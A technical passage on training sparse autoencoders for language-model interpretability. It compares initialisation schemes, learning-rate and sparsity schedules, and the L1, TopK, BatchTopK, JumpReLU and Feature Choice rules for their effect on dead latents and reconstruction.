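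*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) tested keeping the encoder and decoder weights tied throughout training, rather than only starting them equal, on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents. Tying the weights reduced dead latents but made reconstruction worse. The worse reconstruction makes sense because the best direction for detecting a concept is usually not the concept's own direction. When concepts overlap, a good detector has to point partly away from similar concepts to avoid confusing them with its own.

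Another option is to start from the data. Stevens, in *Training SAEs*, a page of practical notes last updated in November 2025, describes a scheme that he credits to Anthropic and Pierre Peigne. It picks one random activation per latent, subtracts the mean, and blends the result with a random vector $r$:

$$w_i = p\,(x_i - \mu) + (1 - p)\,r$$

The decoder is again the transpose of the encoder. Anthropic suggests $p = 0.8$ for SAEs. If the SAE also subtracts the mean and starts with zero biases, a latent built this way almost certainly has a positive pre-activation on the token it came from. Stevens says the method works in practice but doesn't compare dead-latent counts.

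### How long the decoder columns should be

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe gives every decoder column the same starting length, between 0.05 and 1. Anthropic calls the choice of length unprincipled and suggests 0.1 for most cases.

A short calculation shows what the length does. Suppose that all columns have length $r$, the encoder is the transpose, the biases are zero and the activations have no mean offset. Each of the $n$ latents fires on about half of all tokens, and averaging over random directions gives

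$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{n r^2}{2d}\,x$$

With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 0.1$, the untrained SAE returns about 0.16 times its input at 131,072 latents, 1.2 times at a million and 10 times at 8 million. This growth probably explains why Anthropic saw the initial reconstruction loss increase with dictionary size, which it listed as a likely problem for very large dictionaries. Setting $r = \sqrt{2d/n}$ makes this factor 1, which requires a length of 0.25 at 131,072 latents and 0.09 at a million.

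The January 2025 recipe removes the growth differently. It draws each decoder weight uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{d}$ and $1/\sqrt{d}$ (a range that Anthropic first misprinted), which gives columns a length of about 0.58. It then shrinks the encoder as the dictionary grows:

$$W_{\text{enc}} = \frac{d}{n}\,W_{\text{dec}}^\top$$

The exact length doesn't seem to matter much in ordinary dictionaries. *Dimensional Collapse* searched over a grid for the length that minimised the initial loss, and reported little effect within a reasonable range. Gao and colleagues rescaled the encoder so that the first reconstructions were as long as the inputs, but at 131,072 latents this had no effect when they also used the transpose.

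These lengths are meant for inputs of a particular scale. Both Anthropic recipes multiply the whole dataset by one constant so that the average activation has length $\sqrt{d}$, or 64 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. The stated purpose is to make a given penalty coefficient mean the same thing for models of different sizes. Without this step, the coefficients below give a different penalty.

### Weighting the penalty by decoder length

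Holding every decoder column at unit length prevents the autoencoder from lowering the L1 penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening the columns to compensate, but it interferes with the Adam optimiser. Part of each Adam step may change a column's length. Rescaling undoes that change, but Adam's running averages still include the gradient component behind it. Bricken and colleagues therefore removed the component of the gradient along each column before each step.

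The April 2024 recipe drops the constraint and puts the length into the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\|v_i\|_2$$

Lengthening a decoder column no longer lowers the penalty, so the columns can take any length. A latent's strength is the product $z_i \|v_i\|_2$. After training, the researcher can multiply each encoder row and bias by the length of its decoder column and divide the column by the same number, which gives every column unit length without changing the reconstructions.

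Anthropic believed this was the most important change since its 2023 recipe. It did not publish a run with only this change, so the change's effect on dead latents is unknown.

TopK SAEs have no such penalty, and unit-length columns are optional. Gao and colleagues kept them because doing so slightly improved reconstruction. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, lets the lengths vary and multiplies each activation by its column length before choosing the top $k$. Without that multiplication, a latent with a long column and a small activation could lose its place to one that contributes less.

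Without resampling or ghost gradients, the full April recipe left fewer than 1% of latents dead at the end of training, measured over a window of 10 million samples. Anthropic had expanded dictionaries to several million latents without trouble, but its detailed results are for dictionaries of 131,072 latents, trained for 200,000 steps on one-layer and four-layer models.

Gao and colleagues provide some independent support for the April recipe. For their ReLU baselines on GPT-4, they replaced resampling with the recipe's weighted penalty and increased the penalty gradually at the start of training. These SAEs generally had few dead latents, about as many as the TopK SAEs or fewer. Templeton and colleagues used the same weighted penalty, and few latents died in their dictionary with 1 million latents, but many died in their two larger ones. The recipe is a good default for dictionaries up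 to about a million latents. Larger ones will probably need a revival method as well.

### Setting the biases by firing rate

With zero biases and centred activations, every latent initially fires on about half of all tokens. The January 2025 recipe instead runs a sample of data through the untrained encoder and sets each bias so that its latent fires on a fraction $10{,}000/n$ of tokens, where $n$ is the number of latents (Anthropic writes $m$). About 10,000 latents then fire on each token, whatever the dictionary size.

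For a million latents, the target is $10{,}000/1{,}000{,}000$, or 1% of tokens. Let $\theta$ be the level above which a latent fires (zero for ReLU, a learned threshold for JumpReLU), and let $q_i$ be the 99th percentile of $w_i \cdot x$ over the sample. The bias is then

$$b_i = \theta - q_i$$

If $w_i \cdot x$ is Gaussian with mean zero, $q_i$ is 2.33 standard deviations. In the recipe's batch of 32,768 tokens, each latent fires about 328 times, so every latent receives a gradient from the first step. About 10,000 latents fire on each token, compared with about 500,000 if the biases were zero. The lower number is much closer to the few hundred or fewer that should be active at the end of training.

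The rule does not work for small dictionaries. At 20,000 latents the target is 50%, the same as with zero biases, and at 4,096 it would be 244%, which is impossible. Zero biases are the natural choice below about 20,000 latents.

The percentile $q_i$ includes any constant shift that a mean offset adds to $w_i \cdot x$, so the rule cancels the shift for each latent separately. Latents that the offset would have silenced start with the same 1% firing rate as the others. Mean-centring is still useful because, if an uncentred dimension has a value near 1,000, a later change of 0.0001 in its encoder weight moves the latent's pre-activation by about 0.1 on every token.

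Anthropic thinks this initialisation is important for avoiding dead latents, but it doesn't report how many latents die with and without it. The same recipe also adds a pre-activation loss, which reduces dead latents too. Stevens uses a standard random initialisation instead, and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) still starts both biases at zero.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) extends the idea from the first step to the whole run. Its method, Group Bias Adaptation, repeatedly measures how often each latent fires and adjusts its bias to move that frequency towards a target. It divides the latents into groups with different targets, because a single target would suit neither common concepts nor rare ones. This adjustment can revive a dead latent without using gradients.

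### Learning rate, clipping and batch size

Published recipes use Adam with quite different settings:

| Recipe | Peak learning rate | Learning-rate schedule | Tokens per batch | Sparsity schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | linear decay to zero over the last 20% | 2,048 or 4,096 | penalty rises over the first 5% |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | linear decay to zero over the last 20% | 32,768 | penalty rises over the whole run |
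| Gao and colleagues | chosen by sweep | constant | mostly 131,072 | fixed k |
| *Dimensional Collapse* | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 warm-up steps, decay to 1% of the peak over the last 20% | 4,096 | fixed k |
| Brzozowski and Chung | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 warm-up steps, decay over the last 20% | 2,048 | penalty rises over the first 5,000 steps |

A high learning rate kills latents because larger steps more often leave a latent silent on all the data. A silent latent receives no gradient, so it stays dead unless something else changes. When a step instead makes a latent fire too much, the gradient from the next batch corrects it.

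In the April recipe, columns start with length 0.1 and inputs have length $\sqrt{d}$, so pre-activations start with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the gradient steadily pushes a bias down, Adam lowers it by roughly the learning rate at each step. Lowering it by one standard deviation of the pre-activations therefore takes 2,000 steps at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and 100 steps at $10^{-3}$. After 400 steps at the higher rate, the latent fires on only about one token in 30,000. The encoder weights also move, so a latent can die faster than this.

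The right learning rate also depends on the size of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate at which training converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Going from 131,072 latents to 2 million, about 16 times as many, divides that maximum by four. The best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a limited compute budget. For a first run with a batch of about 4,096 tokens, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ is a cautious choice. A sweep over a factor of four in each direction will show whether dead latents increase at the top of the range.

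Four of the five recipes in the table reduce the learning rate over the last fifth of the run, but there is little evidence that this prevents dead latents. Gao and colleagues tried several decay schedules and found no consistent saving in training time, though they noticed anecdotally that the number of dead latents fell when they decayed the learning rate of an SAE already in training. Smaller steps probably kill fewer latents while AuxK continues to revive dead ones.

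Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually from zero, which keeps the first updates small. Without it, Adam's first step moves every weight that has a gradient by about the full learning rate, however small or noisy the gradient is. *Llama Scope* uses a peak rate of $8 \times 10^{-4}$, sixteen times Anthropic's 2024 value, and warms up over 10,000 steps. Both Anthropic recipes list a warm-up for the sparsity penalty but none for the learning rate. None of these groups reports testing how warm-up affects dead latents. A warm-up of a thousand steps is a reasonable precaution because it slows training only slightly.

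Gradient clipping limits the damage from an unusual batch. Both Anthropic recipes scale the gradient down to norm 1 if its norm across all parameters exceeds 1. Without clipping, a few extreme tokens could cause a large step in many latents at once, and would also distort Adam's running averages for many steps. Gao and colleagues needed clipping on GPT-4 activations to prevent runs from diverging at higher learning rates, but did not use it on GPT-2. Stevens also clips at 1 and reports no problems. This is evidence only about stability, and a stable run can still have many dead latents.

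Batch size mainly changes how often a rare latent receives a gradient. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 has a 4% chance of firing in a batch of 4,096 and a 73% chance in a batch of 131,072. With the larger batch, it receives a gradient on most steps, but training on the same amount of data takes 32 times fewer steps. Gao and colleagues found that the final loss hardly depended on batch size once they had retuned the other settings. Batch size can therefore be chosen to suit the hardware, as long as the learning rate is retuned.

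Large batches need a smaller value of Adam's $\varepsilon$, a constant in the denominator of each update that prevents division by zero. Averaging over the batch makes the gradient of a latent that fires on only a few tokens very small. If that gradient is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the constant dominates the denominator and the latent's weights barely change. Gao and colleagues used $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$ in many runs and less in some of the largest, whereas *Dimensional Collapse* kept the common value of $10^{-8}$ with its smaller batches.

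### Raising the sparsity penalty gradually

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists a strong penalty early in training among the causes of dead latents. The April 2024 settings show how this works. With the weighted penalty, an input pushes a live latent up only if the component of the residual along its decoder direction is larger than $\lambda/2$:

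$$e \cdot \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|_2} > \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

The recipe's final $\lambda$ is 5, so the component has to exceed 2.5. The directions are random at the start, so if the activations are centred and vary about equally in all directions, the component has a standard deviation of about 1 and exceeds 2.5 on only 0.6% of tokens. A latent with zero bias fires on 50% of tokens, so about 79 out of 80 firings would push it down. Applying this $\lambda$ from the start would therefore suppress latents before they had learned anything useful.

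The recipe therefore starts $\lambda$ at zero and raises it linearly over the first 5% of training, or 10,000 of its 200,000 steps. After 1,000 steps $\lambda$ is 0.5, and even a latent that still pointed in a random direction would be pushed up on about 80% of its firings. By the time the penalty reaches full strength, many latents should point in directions along which some activations easily exceed 2.5.

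The January 2025 recipe raises the penalty over the entire run. This suits its initial biases, which make about 10,000 latents fire on each token at the start, a number that has to fall by a factor of roughly a hundred. But L0 keeps falling until the end, so a researcher can't judge the final sparsity halfway through. Anthropic published no comparison between the two schedules, and the later recipe also uses a different penalty and activation function. For a ReLU SAE, the evidence is clearer for the 5% ramp, which was part of the recipe that ended with under 1% of latents dead.

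The whole-run ramp also works poorly with Active Subspace Initialization, whose latents drift out of their starting subspace if many of them stay active for long. To avoid this in JumpReLU SAEs, *Dimensional Collapse* uses a constant penalty coefficient and initializes the encoder biases to zero.

### Lowering k during training

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty to raise, but a small $k$ can also cause dead latents. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) describes this problem in a network trained on images of handwritten digits with $k = 15$. The network quickly assigned individual hidden units to groups of similar images. Those units kept being selected and improving, while the others received no gradient. To prevent this, Makhzani and Frey started with $k = 100$, reduced it linearly to 15 over the first half of training, and held it there. This gave all the units a good chance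 of being selected early in training.

*Llama Scope* adapted this schedule, now called k-annealing, to language models. It starts $k$ at the width of the model, 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, and lowers it to the target over the first 10% of steps. Under the approximation from the previous section, with 32,768 latents and activations with an outlier severity $\gamma$ of 3, raising $k$ from 50 to 4,096 at the start of training would reduce the share of latents that never reach the top $k$ in 100,000 tokens from about 94% to about 39%.

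Results from finished SAEs also link small $k$ to dead latents. In *Dimensional Collapse*, the 46% death rate at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream came from an SAE with 32 active latents per input ($k = 32$). The rate was 8% at $k = 64$ and 0.1% at $k = 128$.

It is less certain that annealing itself prevents dead latents. *Llama Scope* reports that annealing improves convergence, but gives no run without it for comparison. It says its SAEs were trained without an auxiliary loss because dead latents were rarely a problem. However, *Dimensional Collapse* found many dead latents in the same collection's SAEs for attention outputs. Annealing over the first 10% of training is easy enough to try whenever the target $k$ is small, but SAEs for attention outputs still need the other remedies.

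### Aligned Training

The transpose sets only the initial encoder and decoder weights. To measure how well they align after training, Brzozowski and Chung computed the inner product $w_i \cdot v_i$ of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors, which they call the alignment score. In SAEs for Pythia-70M, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the scores formed two groups, one with well-aligned latents and one near zero. Latents with higher scores were more likely to reappear in a second, larger SAE (a correlation of 0.65), and automated scoring rated them as somewhat more interpretable (a correlation of 0.32).

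A latent without a bias needs a score of 1 to reconstruct, on its own, an input that lies exactly along its decoder column, $x = c\,v_i$ with $c > 0$. Its activation is $c\,(w_i \cdot v_i)$, so its output is $c\,(w_i \cdot v_i)\,v_i$, which equals the input only if $w_i \cdot v_i = 1$.

Aligned Training holds the score at 1 for every latent throughout training. The optimiser works on a free vector $u_i$, and the SAE computes the encoder row from it:

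$$w_i = u_i + \frac{1 - u_i \cdot v_i}{\|v_i\|_2^2}\,v_i$$

Taking the inner product of both sides with $v_i$ gives exactly 1. The formula fixes the encoder row's component along the decoder column and leaves the rest free, so the encoder can still lean away from overlapping concepts, which tied weights do not allow. The method adds no hyperparameters.

Brzozowski and Chung trained on 50 million tokens from layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 20% were dead, compared with almost none with Aligned Training. The method also brought dead latents close to zero in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, and the advantage remained when they increased training to 500 million tokens. Unlike tying the weights, it generally improved reconstruction too. On Pythia, p-annealing, which gradually replaces the L1 penalty with one closer to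 L0, left about 27% of latents dead on its own and almost none when combined with Aligned Training.

Latents can still die under the constraint, although Brzozowski and Chung describe the effect as structural. The encoder bias is still free, and if it becomes negative enough, the latent never activates on the data. The gradients for $u_i$, $v_i$ and the bias are then all zero, as in any other ReLU SAE. The low death rates are an experimental result that needs testing in more settings.

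The standard SAEs may also have been a weak baseline. 20% of their latents were dead, compared with under 1% in Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, which used the same weighted penalty on a dictionary 32 times larger. The two figures are not strictly comparable because Brzozowski and Chung give no token window for their dead-latent counts. They also trained with a learning rate six times higher than Anthropic's. Rerunning the standard SAE at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ would show how much of the gap comes from the learning rate.

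Brzozowski and Chung tested the method on SAEs trained on the residual streams of two language models, where dead latents are usually a milder problem. They did not try it on attention outputs, activations with a large mean offset such as ESM3's, or dictionaries with millions of latents. Because the constraint does not change the starting bias or the data's mean, there is no obvious reason it would revive latents that an offset makes inactive before the first step.

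## Choosing how sparsity is enforced: L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

The starting weights and learning rate determine how many latents are alive early in a run, but how many stay alive also depends on the rule that keeps most latents at zero on any one token. An SAE can penalise activations (L1), keep only the largest ones (TopK and BatchTopK) or learn a threshold for each latent (JumpReLU), and latents die for different reasons under each method.

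### The L1 penalty

L1 takes the same amount off every activation, large or small. Suppose an input lies exactly along latent $i$'s unit-length decoder column with strength $c$, and no other latent responds. The loss is $(c - z_i)^2 + \lambda z_i$, which is smallest at

$$z_i = \max(0,\; c - \lambda/2)$$

With $\lambda = 5$, the final value in Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, a concept of strength 10 gets an activation of 7.5 and a concept of strength 2 gets zero. A latent eventually dies if its concept never appears with a strength above 2.5, so L1 tends to kill latents for faint concepts, even common ones. Lowering $\lambda$ prevents this but raises L0 across the whole dictionary, and the researcher has to train the autoencoder to find out by how much.

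ReLU makes the problem worse because the encoder bias affects both whether a latent fires and how strongly. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a latent whose pre-activation is high when its concept is present and low, but still positive, when it is absent. If these values are 5 and 1, the latent fires on tokens that don't contain the concept. Lowering the bias by 1 stops the false firings, but the latent then outputs 4 where it should output 5.

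Gao and colleagues measured the shrinkage in trained SAEs. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for the positive activation values that reconstructed each input best. These values were on average larger than the encoder's in ReLU SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between ReLU and TopK SAEs, so the ReLU SAEs had probably also learned a worse dictionary or activated the wrong latents.

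### TopK

TopK drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

This sets L0 to exactly $k$, with no coefficient to tune, and nothing in the loss shrinks the activations. (The code that Gao and colleagues used also applies a ReLU, but it made no visible difference to training because the $k$ largest values were almost always positive.)

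A latent dies under TopK when at least $k$ other latents have higher pre-activations on every token, even if its direction matches a real concept. Most TopK runs add the AuxK loss for this reason, and some lower $k$ during training.

A large dictionary can have more latents than there are activations in a training step. With 16 million latents, $k = 32$ and 131,072 tokens per batch, a step has about 4.2 million activations. Even if no latent fired twice, almost three quarters of the dictionary would get no gradient from the reconstruction loss on that step. Some latents also fire far more often than others, which leaves fewer activations for the rest. When Anthropic compared activation rules in June 2024, 261 latents fired on more than 1% of tokens in a TopK SAE with $k = 50$, compared with 13 in an L1 SAE with an L0 of 38.

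The fixed count is wasteful too, because a token with little content uses as many latents as a complicated one. Gao and colleagues call this "likely suboptimal" and would rather constrain the average number of active latents. They also found that a TopK SAE is fitted to the $k$ it was trained with. Allowing slightly more active latents after training lowered the error, but allowing many more raised it. Adding a second reconstruction loss, computed with $4k$ latents and weighted by one eighth, fixed this but slightly raised the error at the original $k$.

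### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, move the selection from the token to the batch. For $B$ tokens, BatchTopK pools all the pre-activations and keeps the $Bk$ largest. If $\tau$ is the smallest value that makes the cut, latent $i$'s activation on token $t$ is

$$z_{t,i} = a_{t,i}\;\mathbf{1}[a_{t,i} \ge \tau]$$

The average number of active latents is still $k$, but each token can use more or fewer. Take a batch of two tokens, a dictionary of four latents and $k = 2$, with these pre-activations:

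| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Latent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

TopK keeps two values per token, 9 and 8 on the first and 3 and 0.5 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both tokens, which are 9, 8, 7 and 3. If the decoder columns are orthogonal unit vectors and the pre-activations are the true strengths of the concepts, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values. This error is 50.05 for TopK, of which 49 comes from dropping the 7, and 1.3 for BatchTopK.

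Bussmann and colleagues saw the same flexibility in a run on GPT-2, where some tokens used a single latent and others used more than 80. The low counts came mostly from the start-of-text token, which carries almost no information.

BatchTopK changes which latents are at risk of dying. Latent C now gets a gradient, whereas TopK would have left it out of this batch entirely. But if latent B's pre-activation never rose above 0.5, it would die under BatchTopK because it has to compete with strong activations on other tokens. TopK would keep it alive because it ranks second on a token with weak activations. BatchTopK therefore puts latents at risk when their concepts appear only at low strength, much as L1 does.

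Bussmann and colleagues kept the AuxK loss and published no dead-latent counts, so their results don't show whether BatchTopK needs the loss less than TopK does. Some later users of BatchTopK still revive dead latents. For example, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) trains a BatchTopK SAE with only 1,024 latents and $k = 64$, and resamples dead latents every ten epochs.

Selecting across a batch is awkward after training, because a token's active latents would depend on which other tokens happened to be processed with it. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection with a fixed threshold, the smallest surviving activation averaged over many batches:

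$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[\min\{z_{t,i} : z_{t,i} > 0\}\big]$$

If the smallest surviving values in four batches are 3, 2.6, 2.8 and 3.2, then $\theta = 2.9$. A latent whose pre-activation peaks at 2.7 could fire in the second batch during training but will never fire after the conversion, so dead latents are worth counting again with the fixed threshold. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *VFUSE* (2026) both train with BatchTopK and use a fixed threshold afterwards, so the conversion is still current practice.

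### JumpReLU and the straight-through estimator

A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent:

$$z_i = a_i\;\mathbf{1}[a_i > \theta_i], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

Here $\|z\|_0$ is the number of active latents on the token. With a threshold of 2, the latent from the L1 example can output 5 and 0 for its pre-activations of 5 and 1, which removes the false activation without shrinking the correct one.

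The threshold is hard to train with gradient descent. Suppose $\theta_i = 1$ and the latent's pre-activations in a batch are 0.4, 0.97 and 3. Moving the threshold slightly, say to 1.01, changes no output, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta_i$ is zero. Moving it to 0.96 switches on the middle activation and makes the loss jump, but the derivative at 1 doesn't reflect that jump.

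Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this by looking at the loss averaged over all inputs, which changes smoothly because a small fraction of inputs lies close to the threshold wherever it is. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \mid a_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\,\theta_i\, v_i \cdot e$$

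$p_i(\theta_i)$ is the probability density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold. $I_i$ is how much the squared error would grow if the latent switched off on a borderline input. This is exact only if the residual $e$ counts the borderline latent as half on. Switching the latent off would also reduce the sparsity penalty by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $I_i$, the derivative is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold.

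A batch rarely contains an input exactly at the threshold, so the method uses inputs near it. This is the straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the real jump, and the backward pass replaces its derivative with an invented one that is nonzero in a window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold. For the activation and for the count of active latents, the substitutes are

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \theta_i} := -\frac{\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{a_i - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbf{1}[a_i > \theta_i]}{\partial \theta_i} := -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{a_i - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

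where $K(u)$ is 1 for $u$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ and 0 elsewhere. Over a batch of $N$ tokens, the gradient for the threshold becomes

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(I_i(x_t) - \lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{a_i(x_t) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

which is a standard statistical estimate of the true derivative above. For example, let $\theta_i = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, and suppose that 4 of 1,000 tokens have pre-activations between 0.9 and 1.1, with $I_i$ equal to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The sum of $I_i - \lambda$ is $-0.4$, and dividing by $1{,}000 \times 0.2$ gives a gradient of $-0.002$. The borderline firings are on average not worth their cost, so the threshold goes up.

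A narrow window makes the estimate noisy because few tokens fall inside it, and a wide one biases it by including tokens far from the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the shape of $K$ made little difference. They settled on $\varepsilon = 0.001$ for inputs scaled to a mean squared length of 1, and started every threshold at the same value.

With this estimator, the L0 penalty acts only on the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights are trained only to reconstruct the input, so the penalty does not shrink activations. But a latent can still die. If all its pre-activations are more than $\varepsilon/2$ below its threshold, its weights and threshold get zero gradient, so the threshold cannot come back down. With a threshold of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that happens once the latent's largest pre-activation drops below 0.9995. Latents for rare concepts are probably the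 most likely to die this way, since only a handful of borderline tokens determine how their thresholds move.

In practice, JumpReLU SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on Gemma 2 9B activations for 8 billion tokens, had few dead latents without resampling or any auxiliary loss. A latent counted as dead if it fired at most once in about 10 million tokens. TopK with AuxK did about as well. Gated SAEs, an earlier design that uses one set of pre-activations to decide which latents fire and another to set how strongly, had around 40% dead latents at one layer under their original loss, despite resampling. Other parts of the JumpReLU training recipe may partly explain its result, since it also raised $\lambda$ over 10,000 steps and initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder.

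The JumpReLU recipe in Anthropic's January 2025 notes uses a smooth penalty instead of the exact count. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, z_i \|v_i\|_2\big)$$

with a constant $c$. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strong activation costs about the same as a very strong one and has little reason to shrink. Weak activations still feel a push toward zero, which may be part of why the recipe adds a pre-activation loss to keep latents alive. Anthropic had given up on a tanh penalty with ordinary ReLU SAEs in early 2024 because the latents were harder to interpret, though by June it suspected that it had judged the penalty too harshly.

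Bussmann and colleagues object that JumpReLU offers no direct way to set L0, so that hitting a target takes an expensive search over $\lambda$. *Jumping Ahead* does include a way to aim at one, by replacing the penalty with

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|z\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

SAEs trained this way on one layer of Gemma 2 9B ended close to their targets and reconstructed about as well as before. But the penalty as written applies to each token separately, so it also discourages the variation between tokens that makes a threshold more flexible than TopK.

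### Feature Choice

Since latents die by losing places, one fix is to guarantee each latent some. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, turns TopK on its side. Latent $i$ fires on the $m_i$ tokens in the batch where its pre-activation is highest:

$$z_{t,i} = a_{t,i}\;\mathbf{1}\big[a_{t,i} \text{ is among the } m_i \text{ largest of } a_{1,i}, \dots, a_{B,i}\big], \qquad \sum_i m_i = Bk$$

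(Mutual Choice, the other rule in the title, is essentially BatchTopK, developed at the same time.) In the two-token example, each of the four latents gets one place. All four have their higher value on token 1, so the SAE keeps 9, 8, 7 and 1 and leaves token 2 with no active latents. The squared error is 9.3, which is lower than TopK's but higher than BatchTopK's on these numbers. One of the four places goes to latent D's activation of 1.

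Equal quotas fit language badly because some concepts are far more common than others. Ayonrinde instead makes the quota of the $i$-th most common latent proportional to $1/(i + \beta)$, with $\beta \approx 6.8$ for GPT-2, a formula that closely matches the densities in existing SAEs. This recovered over 10% more of the language model's performance than equal quotas did.

Ayonrinde claims that the method "reliably results in *zero dead features* even at large scale". Any latent with a quota of at least one fires in every batch by construction, so this result is guaranteed at small sizes. At large sizes, the published algorithm can round quotas down to zero, which removes the guarantee for those latents. For 16 million latents with $k = 128$ and 131,072 tokens per batch, the formula gives about 93% of latents a quota of zero. Giving every latent a quota of at least one would take almost 2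 million tokens per batch.

The paper's results table lists 0% dead latents for dictionaries of 16 million and 34 million latents, but the experiments it describes use only dictionaries 4 to 32 times as wide as GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or at most 24,576 latents. A dictionary of 34 million latents would have about 52 billion weights at GPT-2's width. The comparison figures come from SAEs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. At about 6,000 latents, where the comparison is more even, plain TopK also had 0.0% dead latents.

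Under Feature Choice, a latent can also count as alive only because its quota forces it to fire. In the largest dictionary described, the rarest latents must fire once in every batch of 1,536 tokens. A concept that occurs on one token in 100,000 appears in only about 1.5% of such batches, so in the rest its latent must fire on something unrelated. Ayonrinde suggests using a fixed threshold to process single tokens after training, but this removes the quotas and the guarantee that every latent fires. Feature Choice is also an optional fine-tuning stage after Mutual Choice training, which still uses two auxiliary losses, AuxK and a variant that also trains rarely used latents before they die. That variant may be more useful than Feature Choice, since it works with other activation rules.

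### Reconstruction results from 2024

Each of these rules equalled or beat its predecessors in the paper that introduced it. On GPT-2 with 32,768 latents, Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed better than ReLU at the same L0 and about as well as Gated SAEs, and its lead over ReLU grew with dictionary size. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK and clearly beat Gated SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues reported that BatchTopK beat TopK on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2, but the results on Gemma were mixed. BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every sparsity level, but JumpReLU degraded the language model's predictions less at $k = 32$ and $k = 64$.

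Anthropic's June 2024 comparison is more independent, because Anthropic had invented neither TopK nor Gated SAEs. The two performed about equally well at reconstruction and much better than Anthropic's L1 SAEs, even though Anthropic had spent less effort tuning them and had added no loss to reduce dead latents. Anthropic also scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which SAE each came from, and found no discernible difference in interpretability between the SAEs. The case against plain L1 is strong, but the differences among TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU are small enough that tuning could account for them.

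### How a badly chosen L0 spoils the latents

These comparisons all treat L0 as a free choice and rank SAEs by their error at a given L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that this can favour the wrong dictionary. They made synthetic activations from 50 known concepts, of which 11 were active on average, and built an SAE whose latents were exactly those concepts. With L0 restricted to 5, this SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88. An SAE trained at the same L0 had an error of only 2.73, even though its latents were mixtures of several concepts.

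This happens because a latent can partly reconstruct concepts that have no active latent of their own. Suppose concepts P and Q are orthogonal directions of strength 1, Q accompanies P 80% of the time, and only P's latent may fire. If the latent points purely along P, the SAE misses Q whenever it appears, and the average squared error is 0.8. If the latent points along P plus 0.8 of Q, the error falls to 0.16. Minimizing the error therefore leads to a latent that represents a mixture of P and Q instead of P alone.

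In a smaller test with five concepts and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with L0 set to 1.8. Even this slightly low L0 moved the latents away from the correct solution. They gained positive components of concepts that tended to appear with their own, and negative components of concepts that tended not to. The negative components could matter more in practice because most concepts in language are unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

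An L0 that is too high also mixes concepts, but it did less damage than one that is too low. When the true L0 was 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 18 still had many correct latents, while training at 5 affected every latent.

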